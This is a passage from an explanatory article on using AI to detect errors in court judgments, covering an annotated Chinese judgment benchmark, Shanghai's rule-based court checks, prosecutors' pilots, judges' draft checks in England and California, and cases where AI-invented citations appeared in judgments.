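# Using AI to check court judgments and sentences

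## What it means to check a court judgment with AI

Checking a court judgment with AI means using a computer system to look for errors in a court's decision, either while the judge is drafting it or after the court has issued it. The system flags a judgment that may be wrong but does not correct it. A judge, prosecutor or lawyer then decides whether it is wrong and what to do about it.

### The parts of a judgment

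A taxi driver in Kangping County, in north-eastern China, drove drunk against the traffic and hit a car. At the hospital, where he had to give a blood sample, he kicked and punched before anyone could subdue him. The court convicted him of dangerous driving and obstruction of official duties. *AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes his case in a collection of 8,700 annotated Chinese criminal judgments built to test AI models.

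His judgment, like the others in the collection, has three parts. The court first sets out the facts it found: the alcohol, the collision and the punch. It then gives its reasons, naming the crimes that the conduct amounts to, citing the articles that apply and weighing whatever makes the punishment heavier or lighter. Last, in the order, it convicts the defendant and sets the punishment, which is called the sentence. The order is the only part that anyone carries out. It is also the shortest on average in the AR-Bench collection, at 88 Chinese characters, compared with 381 for the facts and 287 for the reasons.

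Li and colleagues also made a deliberately wrong version of the taxi driver's judgment. They kept the facts but replaced the reasons and the order, so that the court convicts him of dangerous driving and ignores the obstruction. The new reasons and order agree with each other, so a reader who checks only those two parts will find no error. To find it, the reader has to go back to the facts and work out how the law applies to the punch.

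Even that reader takes the court's findings as given. If a witness lied and the court believed the lie, the judgment may contain no sign of it, and someone would have to re-examine the evidence to find out.

A judgment can be free of error even if another judge would have decided differently. The law usually allows a range of acceptable sentences, and two careful judges can choose different ones. Li and colleagues define an error as an explicit conflict between the judgment and the facts or the statutes, and they expressly exclude reasonable variation within the sentencing range.

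An order can be acceptable even when the judge has not fully explained it. The Judicial Office's *A Review of the Year In the Court of Appeal, Criminal Division* (2026) summarises the English case of Gordon, a mentally ill man who stabbed his father. The judge imposed a restriction order, which limits a patient's release from hospital, although the medical experts had not recommended one. The Court of Appeal thought that the judge should have explained why the order was necessary, but upheld it as a decision "reasonably open to him". A system that treats every gap in the reasons as a wrong decision would therefore get Gordon's case wrong.

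### How courts correct a judgment

Legal systems had ways of correcting judgments long before AI. China's Criminal Procedure Law contains most of the usual ones, and the table below follows its text in the NPC Standing Committee's *Decision of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress* (2018). That text still applies but may soon change. The legislature began deliberating a 55-article draft amendment on 2 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China mulls amendments to Criminal Procedure Law to better protect rights* (2026). In Chinese law, a protest is a prosecutor's formal challenge to a judgment.

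| Route | Who starts it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | The defendant or a private prosecutor, within ten days of receiving the judgment | The next higher court re-examines all the facts and the law, and can revise the judgment or send the case back. If only the defence appealed, it may not punish the defendant more heavily. |
| Protest against a new judgment | The prosecutors' office at the same level as the court, within the same ten days | The higher court makes the same full review, and may also increase the punishment. |
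| Petition for retrial | A party or a near relative, once the judgment has taken effect | The court must retry the case on certain grounds, among them new evidence and an error in applying the law. |
| Retrial that the courts start | The president of the court, through its judicial committee, or a higher court | The retrial can reopen both the facts and the law. |
| Protest against a judgment in effect | A prosecutors' office above the level of the court, or the national one | A new panel of judges must retry the case, or in some cases may tell a lower court to do so. |

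The rule on heavier punishment matters for errors like the one in the altered taxi case. A driver wrongly spared a second conviction has no reason to appeal, and his appeal could not increase his punishment anyway, so the prosecutors have to seek the correction. A victim cannot protest directly, but has five days after receiving the judgment to ask the prosecutors to do so. The prosecutors must then decide and reply within another five days.

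In England and Wales, a defendant needs the court's permission to appeal, and a single judge normally considers the application first. The nearest counterpart to a protest is a reference by the Attorney General, who can ask the Court of Appeal to review a sentence that seems unduly lenient.

The errors that reach the Court of Appeal can be quite plain. In one case from the Judicial Office's review, a judge ordered a young man to comply with the notification rules for sex offenders for five years. The rules did not apply to him, because he had been 17 at the time of the offence and had received a community order instead of imprisonment. In another, a judge ordered a father to pay £10,000 in compensation to the daughter he had abused, without enquiring whether he could pay. The law requires that enquiry, and the Court of Appeal held the order unlawful.

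After ordinary appeals are over, the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), an independent public body, can send a case back to the appeal courts if it finds important evidence or argument that nobody put forward before. The CCRC received 1,541 applications in 2024/25. The courts heard 27 appeals that year in cases the CCRC had referred, and allowed 18 of them. Solicitors Journal's *Record applications received by CCRC* reports a record 1,841 applications the following year.

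Quality control inside a court is less formal. Before a judgment goes out, a colleague or a presiding judge may read it and suggest changes. Afterwards, people in the court can still notice a mistake, but correcting it requires someone to use one of the formal routes. For example, the lawyers and clerks of the Criminal Appeal Office in London prepare cases for the judges. According to the Judicial Office, these staff are often the first to see that a sentence appears unlawful, sometimes in a case where the defendant has challenged only the conviction. They then alert the parties and the court. Of the existing routes, this one is the most similar to an AI check.

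### Caseload as the motive

All of this depends on people reading judgments closely, and the usual argument for using AI is that there are too many to read. Li and colleagues report that appeals in China rose by 65.8% from 2015 to 2024, and they worry that the workload may make review less thorough. Their figure comes from national judicial statistics and is not limited to criminal cases. Chinese courts received over 46 million cases in 2024, according to Xinhua's *Chinese courts see significant progress in case backlog reduction in 2024* (2025), and over 1.2 million of them were criminal cases at first instance.

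Brazil has comparable figures for the same years. Its Superior Court of Justice (STJ), which hears appeals on federal law from the whole country, distributed 332,905 cases to its judges in 2015, according to its *Relatório de Desempenho*. In 2024 it distributed 501,024, about 50% more (STJ, 2024). These figures also cover cases on all subjects.

The Brazilian court invested in generative AI to deal with its caseload, but it also called in 300 temporary judges. In the STJ's *Relatório do Presidente* (2025), its president complains that 33 judges received nearly 500,000 cases in a year, and blames a system in which almost any decision of a lower appeal court can be appealed again. The first temporary judges started in the criminal section in October 2024, and the number of cases awaiting a first decision there fell from 52,250 to about 20,000 by December 2025. The report attributes much of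 that fall to the temporary judges.

Applications to appeal against conviction or sentence have fallen in England and Wales over ten years. The Justice Gap, an online magazine about law, reported 1,518 applications against conviction and 4,518 against sentence in the year to September 2015. Ten years later, the Judicial Office counted 1,117 and 2,580. Yet the number of outstanding cases rose from 1,962 to 3,593 between 2020/21 and 2024/25, while yearly applications rose by only about 5%. The Judicial Office points to more complex cases and more applicants without a lawyer.

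Caseload is therefore only a partial argument for using AI. A rise in appeals means that more people are contesting judgments, but not necessarily that courts are making more mistakes. Someone also has to read the judgments the system flags, and if most of them turn out to be sound, the system has added to the workload.

### Prediction, drafting and review

Most of the systems discussed today use a language model, an AI model trained on large amounts of text that can read and write prose. Given a judgment and a question about it, the model writes an answer in ordinary language. Unlike a system that handles only numbers and categories, it can therefore work with the reasons a court gives.

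Such a system raises a flag, with or without an explanation, to signal that a judgment may be wrong. A flag gives someone a reason to look at the judgment but has no legal force. Only a person or body with the right to use one of the formal routes can take the matter to a court.

Lawyers and engineers also use language models on judgments for other purposes, and the uses are easy to confuse. In the taxi driver's case, a prediction system would receive the facts and return the likely charge and prison term. A drafting system would receive similar material and write the reasons and the order. A reviewing system would receive the finished judgment, including the court's reasons and order, and check whether they fit the facts and the law.

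Beyond their inputs, prediction and review differ more fundamentally in how they treat the court's decision. Researchers usually score prediction systems by how often they agree with the court, which assumes the decision is correct, while review checks whether it is. Li and colleagues class review as error identification, or anomaly detection, and compare it to fact-checking.

Comparing judgments with a model's predicted outcomes is an unreliable way to find errors. A judgment that departs from the prediction may be lawfully lenient. A model trained on past judgments will also learn the courts' habitual mistakes and predict them, so the comparison will miss judgments that repeat those mistakes.

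Drafting and review are harder to separate once a case is on appeal. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for writing second-instance judgments, requires a model to compare the first judgment with the appellant's complaints and correct errors of fact or law. Unlike drafting a verdict directly from the facts, this involves a good deal of review. But the appellant's complaints indicate where to look, and a system that reads judgments nobody has complained about doesn't have that guidance.

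An AI check also has to find something rare. In England, the Court of Appeal allowed 387 appeals against sentence in the year to September 2025. That was 54% of the sentence appeals it decided after a full hearing, but equal to only about 15% of the 2,580 applications it received that year. Those applications came from defendants who already thought something was wrong, so the share of all sentences that an appeal court would change is presumably much smaller. Appeals alone cannot show how small, because some errors are never appealed. Staff of the Criminal Appeal Office, for example, find unlawful sentences in appeals about something else.

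Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model finds errors in judgments when errors are rare. If two judgments in a hundred are wrong, a model that calls every judgment correct will be right 98 times out of 100 without finding any errors.

### Before and after the court issues the judgment

A draft check takes place before the judge issues the judgment, while post-judgment review takes place afterwards to decide whether someone should seek to correct what the court has done. The same model could do both on the same text, but what happens after it flags a problem would differ.

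While the judgment is a draft, the judge can change any of it. If the AI flags a real error, the judge can rewrite a paragraph or recalculate a fine without anyone outside the court knowing. A false flag may waste only a few minutes of the judge's time. But the parties do not see the draft or the flag, so they cannot object if a bad suggestion changes the result.

In China, a judgment normally becomes binding once the ten days for appeal and protest have passed without either, and the authorities then carry it out. A petition does not stop enforcement, although a court that has begun a retrial may suspend the original order. The retrial should normally take no more than three months but can be extended if necessary, so it may come too late to help someone serving a short sentence.

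The law also requires stronger grounds at this stage. A judge may alter a draft because of a doubt, but a Chinese prosecutor who protests a judgment, or a court president who refers a case to the judicial committee, must have found a "definite error". Li and colleagues designed their task for this later stage, to help decide whether to seek a retrial. If a prosecutor protests a correct judgment because of a mistaken flag, the defendant has to go through another hearing and may risk a heavier sentence.

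## Who checks judgments with AI today

Courts in Shanghai routinely run automatic checks on judgments. Chinese prosecutors have piloted a system that looks for judgments to challenge, and one of England's most senior judges puts his own drafts through an office chatbot. Two courts in California are trying out a product that drafts documents for judges and checks its own drafts. South Korea's courts had only a plan in early 2026. The people behind these systems have said much more about what the systems do than about how often they are right.

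### China's prosecutors

Prosecutors have the most direct use for post-judgment review because they can file a protest, a formal challenge, against a judgment that the AI flags. From December 2022 to June 2023, China's Supreme People's Procuratorate, the national prosecutors' office, organised a pilot of the Criminal Trial Supervision Intelligent Assistance System in nine prosecutors' offices, including Beijing's. The system read criminal judgments and picked out possible errors that might give prosecutors grounds for a protest.

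The Blavatnik School of Government's *China* (2025), an Oxford University overview of AI in Chinese criminal justice, says the system gave prosecutors more cases to take up and improved the quality of their challenges, but it gives no figures to support either claim. Judging the pilot even roughly would require knowing how many judgments the system checked, how many it flagged and how many of those flags prosecutors confirmed. The pilot also began a month after the release of ChatGPT, so its results would be a poor guide to what today's language models can do.

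In 2025 the national office started a broader programme called "1+N". Under it, the national office (the "1") and the provincial offices that meet its conditions (the "N") are to build AI tools for handling cases, supervising other authorities, managing staff and serving the public. This description comes from a specification for upgrading the AI system of Shanghai's prosecutors, the Shanghai Government Procurement Network's *检察法律监督通用认知基础语言模型子系统（2026年升级改造）建设项目采购需求*.

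The Shanghai project covers twelve common types of crime, including dangerous driving, theft, fraud and drug offences. The contractor will have to process more than 20 million pages of case files. It must also improve existing functions, including one for reviewing the results of judgments. The software takes three documents from the same case: the police's recommendation to prosecute, the indictment and the judgment. It extracts the key items from each, compares them in a table and links every item to its place in the original. It also marks the differences, which a prosecutor can then examine.

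Such a comparison could catch the altered judgment in the taxi driver's case. If the prosecutors had charged him with both crimes, the table would show that the court had convicted him of only one. The comparison would require no knowledge of the law on obstructing officials. But if the police and prosecutors had also overlooked the punch, the table would show no difference between the three documents. A difference also isn't always an error, since a court may have good reason to reject a charge.

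The specification requires all the project's AI assistants, including those that draft documents and search for laws, to answer with at least 90% accuracy. Even if the contractor meets this target, prosecutors will not know what share of wrong judgments the system finds. The document also appears to contain some copying mistakes. For instance, its entry for searching drug cases describes a check on whether the police have held suspects for too long.

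Some provinces already use AI routinely in prosecutions. Anhui's prosecutors launched a province-wide system in April 2025 and have used it in thousands of criminal cases, according to official reports cited by the Blavatnik School of Government. Among other functions, the system reviews case files, looks for inconsistencies and recommends statutes. The school's overview lists no function specifically for checking finished judgments, so Anhui's figures cannot substitute for results from the nine-office pilot.

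On 10 March 2026, the national office published four white papers on its work. They describe how prosecutors use big-data models and AI in criminal, civil, administrative and public-interest cases, according to *China prosecutors embed big data, AI as digital supervision gains traction* (2026) by MLex, a legal news service. MLex reports that prosecutors handled 3.467 million cases in 2025, but that figure measures their workload and does not show how many errors AI helped them find or how many flags were false.

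### Shanghai's digital court

Shanghai's courts began building what they call a "digital court" in 2023. Jia Yu, president of the city's High People's Court, describes it in *论数字法院* (2024), or "On Digital Courts". His article is well informed about procedures but not an independent evaluation, because he leads the institution it covers.

Jia argues that courts have no systematic quality control. They rely on appeals and on reviewing some cases afterwards, and judges with heavy caseloads concentrate on finishing on time. Problems often emerge only when a party petitions or the public protests. Jia wants courts to check every case as it proceeds, much as a factory inspects products on the line.

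AI software first turns documents into data. The Shanghai courts used it to process 4.83 million judgments and other decisions from six years, along with complaints, defences and other files. It extracted more than 1.34 billion pieces of information, such as who the parties were, what they claimed and what the court ordered. The courts can also use over 140 kinds of government data, including records of residents, vehicles and companies that have closed.

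The courts then run checks on this data. Each check, which Jia calls an "application scenario", looks for a particular kind of problem. Much of the AI's work is reading the documents, while a rule written by people determines what counts as suspicious. This is different from giving a language model a judgment and asking whether anything is wrong with it.

Some of the checks find errors that nobody could see by reading a single judgment. For example, compulsory motor insurance limits what the insurer must pay for an accident. If several victims of the same crash sue separately, each judgment may look correct, but together they may order the insurer to pay more than the limit. Another check compares criminal and civil cases to see whether two courts have ordered a defendant to repay the same loss. A third looks for drug cases in which the court has left out the defendant's earlier drug offences.

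Other checks target the people who come to court. One found 923 cases in which people were suspected of using forged car-sale agreements to sue for auction proceeds. The proceeds came from the sale of Shanghai number-plate rights that had belonged to defunct companies. Jia says the courts dealt with these cases according to law, but does not say how many turned out to be fraudulent.

The system also alerts senior judges to lawyers whose clients receive suspended sentences unusually often. The judges must then examine those lawyers' cases closely for possible corruption. A high rate is only a reason to investigate, because the lawyer may be good or may choose cases carefully. The alert does not show whether any particular sentence is wrong.

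### How a Shanghai check is built

Judges propose the checks themselves, usually because they have noticed a recurring mistake, and each proposal has to be specific enough for a computer to apply. For example, Chinese law generally requires a heavier punishment for someone who commits another intentional crime serious enough for imprisonment within five years of finishing a prison term. A judge who sees that colleagues sometimes overlook this rule might propose flagging any judgment that records such a history but does not mention the rule.

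A project team then builds a model of the check on a platform that requires little programming. The team runs the model on its own court's past cases and reads every flagged case. Some flags will be false. For example, a model that ignored age would flag correct judgments, because the rule on repeat offenders does not apply to people who were under 18 at the time of the crime. The team changes the model and tries again until the share of flags that point to a real error, called precision, reaches a required level.

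The next test uses past cases from the whole city. Each court examines the flags on its own cases, and the team makes further changes. If the court's digital office and the relevant legal department approve, the check goes into the case-management system for a trial run. There it runs automatically when a case reaches a certain point, such as filing, the hearing or closing, and warns the judge or a senior colleague.

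Judges who receive a warning must give feedback within a set time. The team adjusts the check again based on how many warnings it has produced and how often judges found them helpful. The court formally accepts the check only after a trial period. The team must still revise it after that if it produces too many warnings, rarely helps or goes a long time without producing any. The court withdraws checks that the team does not fix or no longer needs.

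This is a careful way to reduce false flags, but it is less useful for finding what the check missed. A team that reads only the flagged cases will not notice a repeat offender whose earlier sentence the software failed to extract. To find such cases, someone would have to read a sample of the unflagged judgments, a step Jia does not mention.

By June 2024, Shanghai's courts had received more than 6,000 proposals and built 1,390 models. They had put over 590 of the models into wider use, including more than 320 built into the case-management system. About one proposal in twenty had therefore reached that system, although many of the others may still have been in progress. The totals also include tools unrelated to errors in judgments, such as those for public services and court administration. Jia does not say how many warnings the system has sent or how many errors judges have confirmed.

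The court's response to a confirmed error depends on how serious the error is. It notifies those responsible about minor flaws and has procedural problems corrected, but a seriously wrong judgment has to go through the formal retrial process. Correcting even a small slip in an issued judgment requires a separate ruling, which is one reason to prefer a warning before the judgment is issued. A judge who ignores a warning can be investigated if a major error follows.

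### The second phase in Shanghai

The courts have since ordered a second phase of the supervision system. The contractor must complete it, including at least a month of trial operation, by 31 December 2026. The project's specification, the Shanghai High People's Court's *上海“数字法院”（二期）－数助监督子系统建设项目采购需求*, shows much more clearly what the checks look for.

It lists 39 checks on criminal cases under three headings: case management, the wording of judgments and procedure. Several concern mistakes that could affect the outcome, such as failing to treat a defendant as a repeat offender or applying an old version of the law on bribery. Others look for a judgment that leaves out the defence lawyer's arguments, does not tell the defendant about the right to appeal or gives the wrong date, and one checks units of measurement.

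Most of these checks look for something specific, such as a missing passage, a date, or an article that the court should have cited. The platform in neighbouring Jiangsu works differently. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, it warns when a sentence is too far from a predicted one. Judging by their names, none of Shanghai's 39 checks tests whether the court's reasons as a whole support its decision, so a judgment could pass them all and still rest on a bad argument.

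Hundreds of checks can produce too many warnings, so the second phase combines related checks to send a judge one message instead of several. For example, the project merges separate models for fines in theft, corruption, financial fraud and tax cases. The system will also make alerts silent or force them on the user, depending on how serious the possible error is. If judges leave a low-risk alert unanswered for long enough, the system can temporarily force it on them too.

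One group of checks compares related cases and shows its warnings in a pop-up to the person mainly responsible for the case. The presiding judge, the other judges and the clerk can see the warnings, but the pop-up does not interrupt them.

The court will evaluate each check largely by the percentage of responses that rate it helpful. This figure is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a judge may rate a warning helpful as a reminder even though the draft was already correct, or dismiss a correct warning without reading it properly. The court also plans to publish honour rolls of the best departments, checks and courts, which could encourage people to rate their colleagues' work generously. Perhaps for this reason, the specification calls for separate figures on unhelpful ratings from courts that did not build the check.

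Adding a second level of feedback, with answers such as "checked and changed", is more promising. If judges used that answer consistently, the court could count how often a warning led to a correction. It would still need to confirm that the correction was right, but it would learn much more than it does from a "helpful" button.

### Draft checks in England and South Korea

A judge can also check a draft with a general-purpose AI assistant. In a speech on 22 April 2026, *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), Sir Colin Birss, the Chancellor of the High Court, described how he does this. When he has finished writing a judgment, he asks a secure version of Microsoft Copilot to identify internal inconsistencies. He finds it "remarkably effective". He does not always agree with the suggestions, but he has clarified the wording of some drafts because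 of them.

Birss repeated the point two weeks later. According to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026), he said the tool often spots ways to make a judgment clearer but is not always correct. He has not published how many of its suggestions were right or how many inconsistencies it missed.

All judges in England and Wales have access to the secure Copilot. Each judge decides whether to use it and remains fully responsible for whatever they issue. Birss was describing only his own practice, which he had recently adopted. He did not say how many other judges do the same. He is responsible for courts that hear business and property disputes, so his experience may not apply to criminal sentences.

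Another judge is less impressed. In *Judging AI*, the legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg quotes a part-time judge who calls the secure Copilot "not very adept" and says it is worse than the big commercial models at finding sources of law. This judge uses language models to comment on the bias, tone, consistency and readability of the judge's own published judgments. The purpose is to help the judge write better judgments, not to reopen cases.

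Birss's method takes little effort because the model requires only the draft, but this also limits what it can find. It may detect that a sum of money changes between two paragraphs, but it cannot detect that the judge has misquoted a witness unless the draft reveals it. Birss also points out that language models do not answer the same question the same way every time. A judge who runs the check twice may get different lists of problems, whereas a fixed rule like those in Shanghai should give the same answer for the same data.

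South Korea's judiciary wants an official system to include checks of draft judgments, but has started with legal research. The Korea Times' *AI expected to streamline dockets, reduce backlogs in Korean courts* reported in February 2026 that the National Court Administration was evaluating a pilot of its own AI platform. The platform searches court records, including every ruling since 2013, and keeps the work on the judiciary's secure network.

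A second phase, which could begin development in 2026, would summarise the parties' filings and identify the issues in dispute. Checking draft rulings for logical errors and awkward phrasing would come later, but the newspaper gives no date for it. This order makes some sense, because if the system can already read the case file by then, it may be able to compare a draft with the parties' arguments as well as check it for internal consistency.

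### Learned Hand in California

In the United States, the Los Angeles and Riverside county courts are testing Learned Hand, a product that uses language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to do some of the work of a judge's law clerk. It drafts orders and research memos, and checks its drafts before a judge relies on them.

The software processes case materials that the court uploads or transfers from its case-management system. Legaltech Hub's directory entry, *Learned Hand AI*, says the software then extracts the relevant facts and organises its work around particular types of motion (requests for a court order). According to Hoodline (2026), the companies say that it links its output to material in the case file, so that judges and staff can see where each point came from. It also checks its own work in several rounds.

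This can catch a kind of mistake that Birss's method cannot. If the draft says that a contract was signed in March and the contract says May, comparing the draft with the file can reveal the difference. But the product is checking text that it wrote itself, and tests of how well it does so would not show how well it finds mistakes in a human judge's reasoning. The judge may have misunderstood a rule, and a link to the file would not help to find that mistake.

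The Los Angeles trial is much larger than Riverside's. Los Angeles has a contract worth about $314,000 and began its pilot in February 2026, as CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reports. Six judges and their research attorneys use the product, mainly to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings in civil cases. Riverside has a $10,000 agreement. Seven of its attorneys have access to the product and use it mainly for research memos. The court says they do not use it to draft tentative rulings.

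Neither court is using it to review criminal judgments, but the Los Angeles contract allows tests on two kinds of criminal motion, those to exclude evidence from a trial and those seeking relief after a conviction. At a lunch in March, two judges who lead the court's criminal branch told colleagues that the product could one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which allows people to challenge a conviction or sentence on the grounds of racial bias.

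A judge who was there told CalMatters that the product might write a tentative decision on whether a petition should go further, and feared that courts would stick to that first analysis. The company and the court both deny planning this use, although a court spokesperson confirmed that the contract permits it. For now, this use is further from being put into practice than South Korea's plan.

Learned Hand says it tests its product for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results by 26 May 2026. The Los Angeles court reviews the product every three months and says it expects the same standard of work as it does from a law clerk or research attorney. Officials would not explain in detail how they will decide whether the product is safe to use in criminal cases.

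The court also says it is testing the product on motions that judges have already decided, although the contract allows tests on live cases. Decided motions are safer to test on, and the product's draft can be compared with the judge's ruling. As with prediction systems, though, that ruling may be wrong.

### What other courts report

These are not the only systems that lack results. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a body of the Council of Europe, keeps a public list of AI and other digital tools for courts. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counts 176 tools, mostly in Europe. CEPEJ added 51 in 2025 and classes 33 of these as decision support, a broad category that includes summarising documents and calculating sentences.

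Few of the examples in the report are closely related to checking judgments. The closest is a Bulgarian system that learns from anonymised court decisions and produces drafts based on binding case law and cases chosen by senior judges. Its developers intend to add tools for detecting inconsistencies and differences in how courts decide similar cases. CEPEJ also found that countries do not systematically collect and analyse data on what their AI tools achieve, so there may be nobody responsible for finding out whether a tool works, even when it is used daily.

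| System | Status | When it checks | What it reads | Who sees the result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Chinese procuratorates | Pilot, ended June 2023 | After judgment | Criminal judgments | Prosecutors | No figures reported |
| Shanghai prosecutors' document comparison | Upgrade ordered | After judgment | Police recommendation, indictment and judgment | Prosecutors | 90% target for AI assistants in general |
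| Shanghai courts | Routine use; second phase due by the end of 2026 | Before and after judgment | Judgments, case files and government data | Judges, court staff and senior judges | No total for confirmed errors |
| Sir Colin Birss's draft check | One judge's own practice | Before judgment | The draft | The judge | Personal impression |
| South Korean courts | Plan for a later phase | Before judgment | Draft rulings | Judges | Not yet built as of February 2026 |
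| Learned Hand in California | Two pilots | Before judgment | The case file and its own draft | Judges and research attorneys | No results published by May 2026 |

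## Deciding which errors to look for

When a team decides which errors to look for in judgments, it is more useful to ask what a checker would need to detect each error than how serious the error is, because seriousness does not determine what the team has to build. Sometimes the checker needs only the judgment, and sometimes it also needs a statute, an earlier case or the evidence.

The table below sorts errors in this way. It is broader than the six-type classification in AR-Bench, the collection of Chinese criminal judgments.

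| Error | Is there a definite right answer? | What the checker needs | How an appeal court usually treats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a fixed rule, such as a sentence outside the statutory range | Yes, if the facts are right | The judgment and the law in force at the relevant time | Decides the question afresh |
| An authority that does not exist or does not support the point | Yes for existence and quotations; lawyers may disagree about meaning | The judgment and the full text of the cases and statutes cited | Decides the legal point afresh, but courts differ on whether an invented authority is enough to set a decision aside |
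| Reasons that contradict the order or omit a finding | Usually for a contradiction, less often for an omission | The judgment and, for omissions, the charges and the parties' arguments | Decides whether the reasons are adequate, but may uphold the order anyway |
| A discretionary choice outside the reasonable range | No, only a range with disputed edges | Full details of the case, and similar cases | Defers to the first judge unless the choice is clearly outside the range |
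| Wrong facts, or evidence wrongly admitted | Often in principle, but it may be impossible to establish | The evidence, a record of the hearing and sometimes new evidence | Defers on the facts, but looks more closely at whether the judge applied the rules of evidence correctly |

### How closely appeal courts look

The last column concerns the standard of review, which is how much weight an appeal court gives to the first judge's view. On a question of law, the court usually gives it none. If the first judge misread a statute, the appeal judges can read it themselves and substitute their own answer. American lawyers call this *de novo* review.

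Appeal courts are more cautious about changing discretionary decisions, because the law leaves the choice to the first judge, and replacing one reasonable choice with another would only move the decision to a different judge. In England, the Court of Appeal generally reduces a sentence only if it is manifestly excessive or wrong in principle. It showed the same deference when it upheld the restriction order on Gordon, the man who stabbed his father.

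Courts in many countries also defer to the first judge's findings of fact, mainly because that judge heard the witnesses. China is an exception, at least in law, because its appeal courts must review the whole case.

These standards affect how useful a flag is. If a system correctly reports that a sentence exceeds the legal maximum, an appeal court can rarely let it stand. But if the system reports that a sentence seems harsh, a lawyer still has to show that no reasonable judge would have imposed it. A team that ignores this difference may produce many flags that experienced lawyers agree with but cannot use.

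### Checking a fixed rule

Suppose the law sets a fine of one to five times the sum involved in the offence. If the sum is 20,000 yuan, the fine must be between 20,000 and 100,000 yuan. A fine of 150,000 yuan is therefore unlawful, whatever reasons the judge gives. A program can find this error by extracting the sum from the facts and the fine from the order, then checking whether the fine is more than five times the sum.

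Now suppose the judge has wrongly recorded the sum as 30,000 yuan. Five times 30,000 is 150,000, so the same fine passes the check. The program's arithmetic is correct, but the defendant has to pay 50,000 yuan more than the law allows. Comparing the judgment with the indictment would reveal the mistake if the prosecutors had written 20,000. If they had made the same mistake, someone would have to check the bank records or other evidence of the sum.

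The program can also flag a lawful fine. If the judge convicted the defendant of two offences and the order gives only the total, 150,000 yuan may be the sum of two lawful fines. Chinese judgments often give large sums in units of ten thousand, so a program that misses the unit could read 150,000 yuan as 15 and flag the fine as too low.

The program also needs the right version of the law, because the current statute may not apply if the legislature has changed the range since the offence. Someone who knows the law has to decide which version applies and whether there are exceptions, and then keep the rule up to date. The program can then apply the rule to thousands of judgments at almost no cost.

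Some clear rules are easier to check than others. A program would need only the young man's age and sentence to determine that the notification rules for sex offenders did not apply to him in the English case. The duty to enquire whether an offender can afford compensation is just as clear but harder to check, because a judge may make the enquiry in court and not mention it in the written reasons. A program that flagged every judgment with no mention of an enquiry would need a record of the hearing to determine which judges had failed to make one.

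### Checking an authority

To support a legal point, a judge cites an authority, usually a statute or an earlier judgment. People have always made mistakes in citations, but language models have added a new kind, known as hallucination. They can produce a case that never existed, with a plausible name, a law report reference and a quotation.

In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the Supreme Court of India looked up six earlier cases that an insolvency tribunal had relied on. Three did not exist. Two were real and had the correct references, but the paragraphs that the tribunal quoted from them were invented. The remaining citation also had an invented paragraph, and its reference belonged to a case with a different name.

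A program could find all six without understanding the law, but it would need three different checks. Looking up the references would expose the three cases that do not exist. Comparing the name of each case with its reference would expose the mismatch. To find the invented paragraphs attributed to the two correctly cited cases, the program would have to search the full text of each case for the quoted words.

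Checking whether a real case supports the judge's point is harder, because someone has to read the case. The problem is common in lawyers' work. In *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025*, a ruling of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in India, Tilhari quotes an English judgment about 45 citations that one side had put before a court in London. Eighteen cited cases that did not exist. Many of the others cited cases that lacked the quotations attributed to them, did not support the point or were irrelevant. A program that only checked whether the cases existed would have caught the 18 and passed the rest.

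Such a lookup can also flag a real case. In another English case that Tilhari quotes, the solicitors' regulator listed 27 authorities that it said it could not find or that were otherwise wrong. The judge thought the regulator had wrongly criticised two of them. The litigant had misspelled the name of one and attributed the other to the wrong court. A recent or unpublished judgment may also be missing from the database, so a failed search is a reason to look further and not proof that the case is fake.

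### Judgments that contained invented material

Lawyers and litigants are responsible for most of the known examples, but several judges have also issued decisions containing fabricated or badly wrong material.

On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers wrote to him three weeks later. According to a summary of their letter by Grassley (2025), the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, the opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that they were not alleged to have made, quoted passages that were not in the cited cases, and misreported how some of those cases had ended.

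Neals (2025) later explained that a law student working for him had used ChatGPT for research without permission. His staff had then published an early draft by mistake. Neals withdrew it the day after the lawyers wrote to him. Grassley notes that Neals issued a new opinion in August, refusing the defendants' request to dismiss the lawsuit. Neals also replaced his spoken ban on using generative AI for research and drafting with a written one. Grassley complained that the new opinion did not mention the withdrawn one, but Neals quoted a footnote in it that did.

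Something similar happened in Mississippi three weeks after the New Jersey opinion. The federal judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that his order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted a statute and made claims that the court's record did not support. The order also referred to declarations by four people who had nothing to do with the case.

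The defendants asked the court to correct the order, and the plaintiffs did not object. Wingate replaced it within three days. Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to draft the order from public documents in the case, and that his staff had again published an early draft instead of a final one. A second clerk must now review every draft independently, and the final draft must come with printed copies of all the cases it cites. Checking for these copies would reveal an invented case, but it would not have revealed that four of the people named in the order had no part in the lawsuit. To catch that error, the second clerk would have to compare the draft with the case file.

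Both judges already used citation-checking tools that included AI, but the erroneous drafts had not gone through the usual review. A better tool might not have helped, but a system that prevented anyone from publishing an opinion before the checks were complete would have.

In August 2025, a trial judge in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh cited four invented precedents in a land dispute. The defendants had asked her to strike out a report by a lawyer the court had appointed to inspect the land, and she refused. When they challenged her decision, their lawyer told the High Court that he could not find any of the four cases by name or by reference. One of the references, as the higher courts reproduce it, gives the year as 1071, an error that a simple date check would catch.

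The High Court asked the trial judge for an explanation. She said she had used an AI tool for the first time and had believed the cases were real. After the court's request, she searched for them and found nothing. In January 2026, Tilhari accepted her explanation and upheld her decision, for reasons discussed below.

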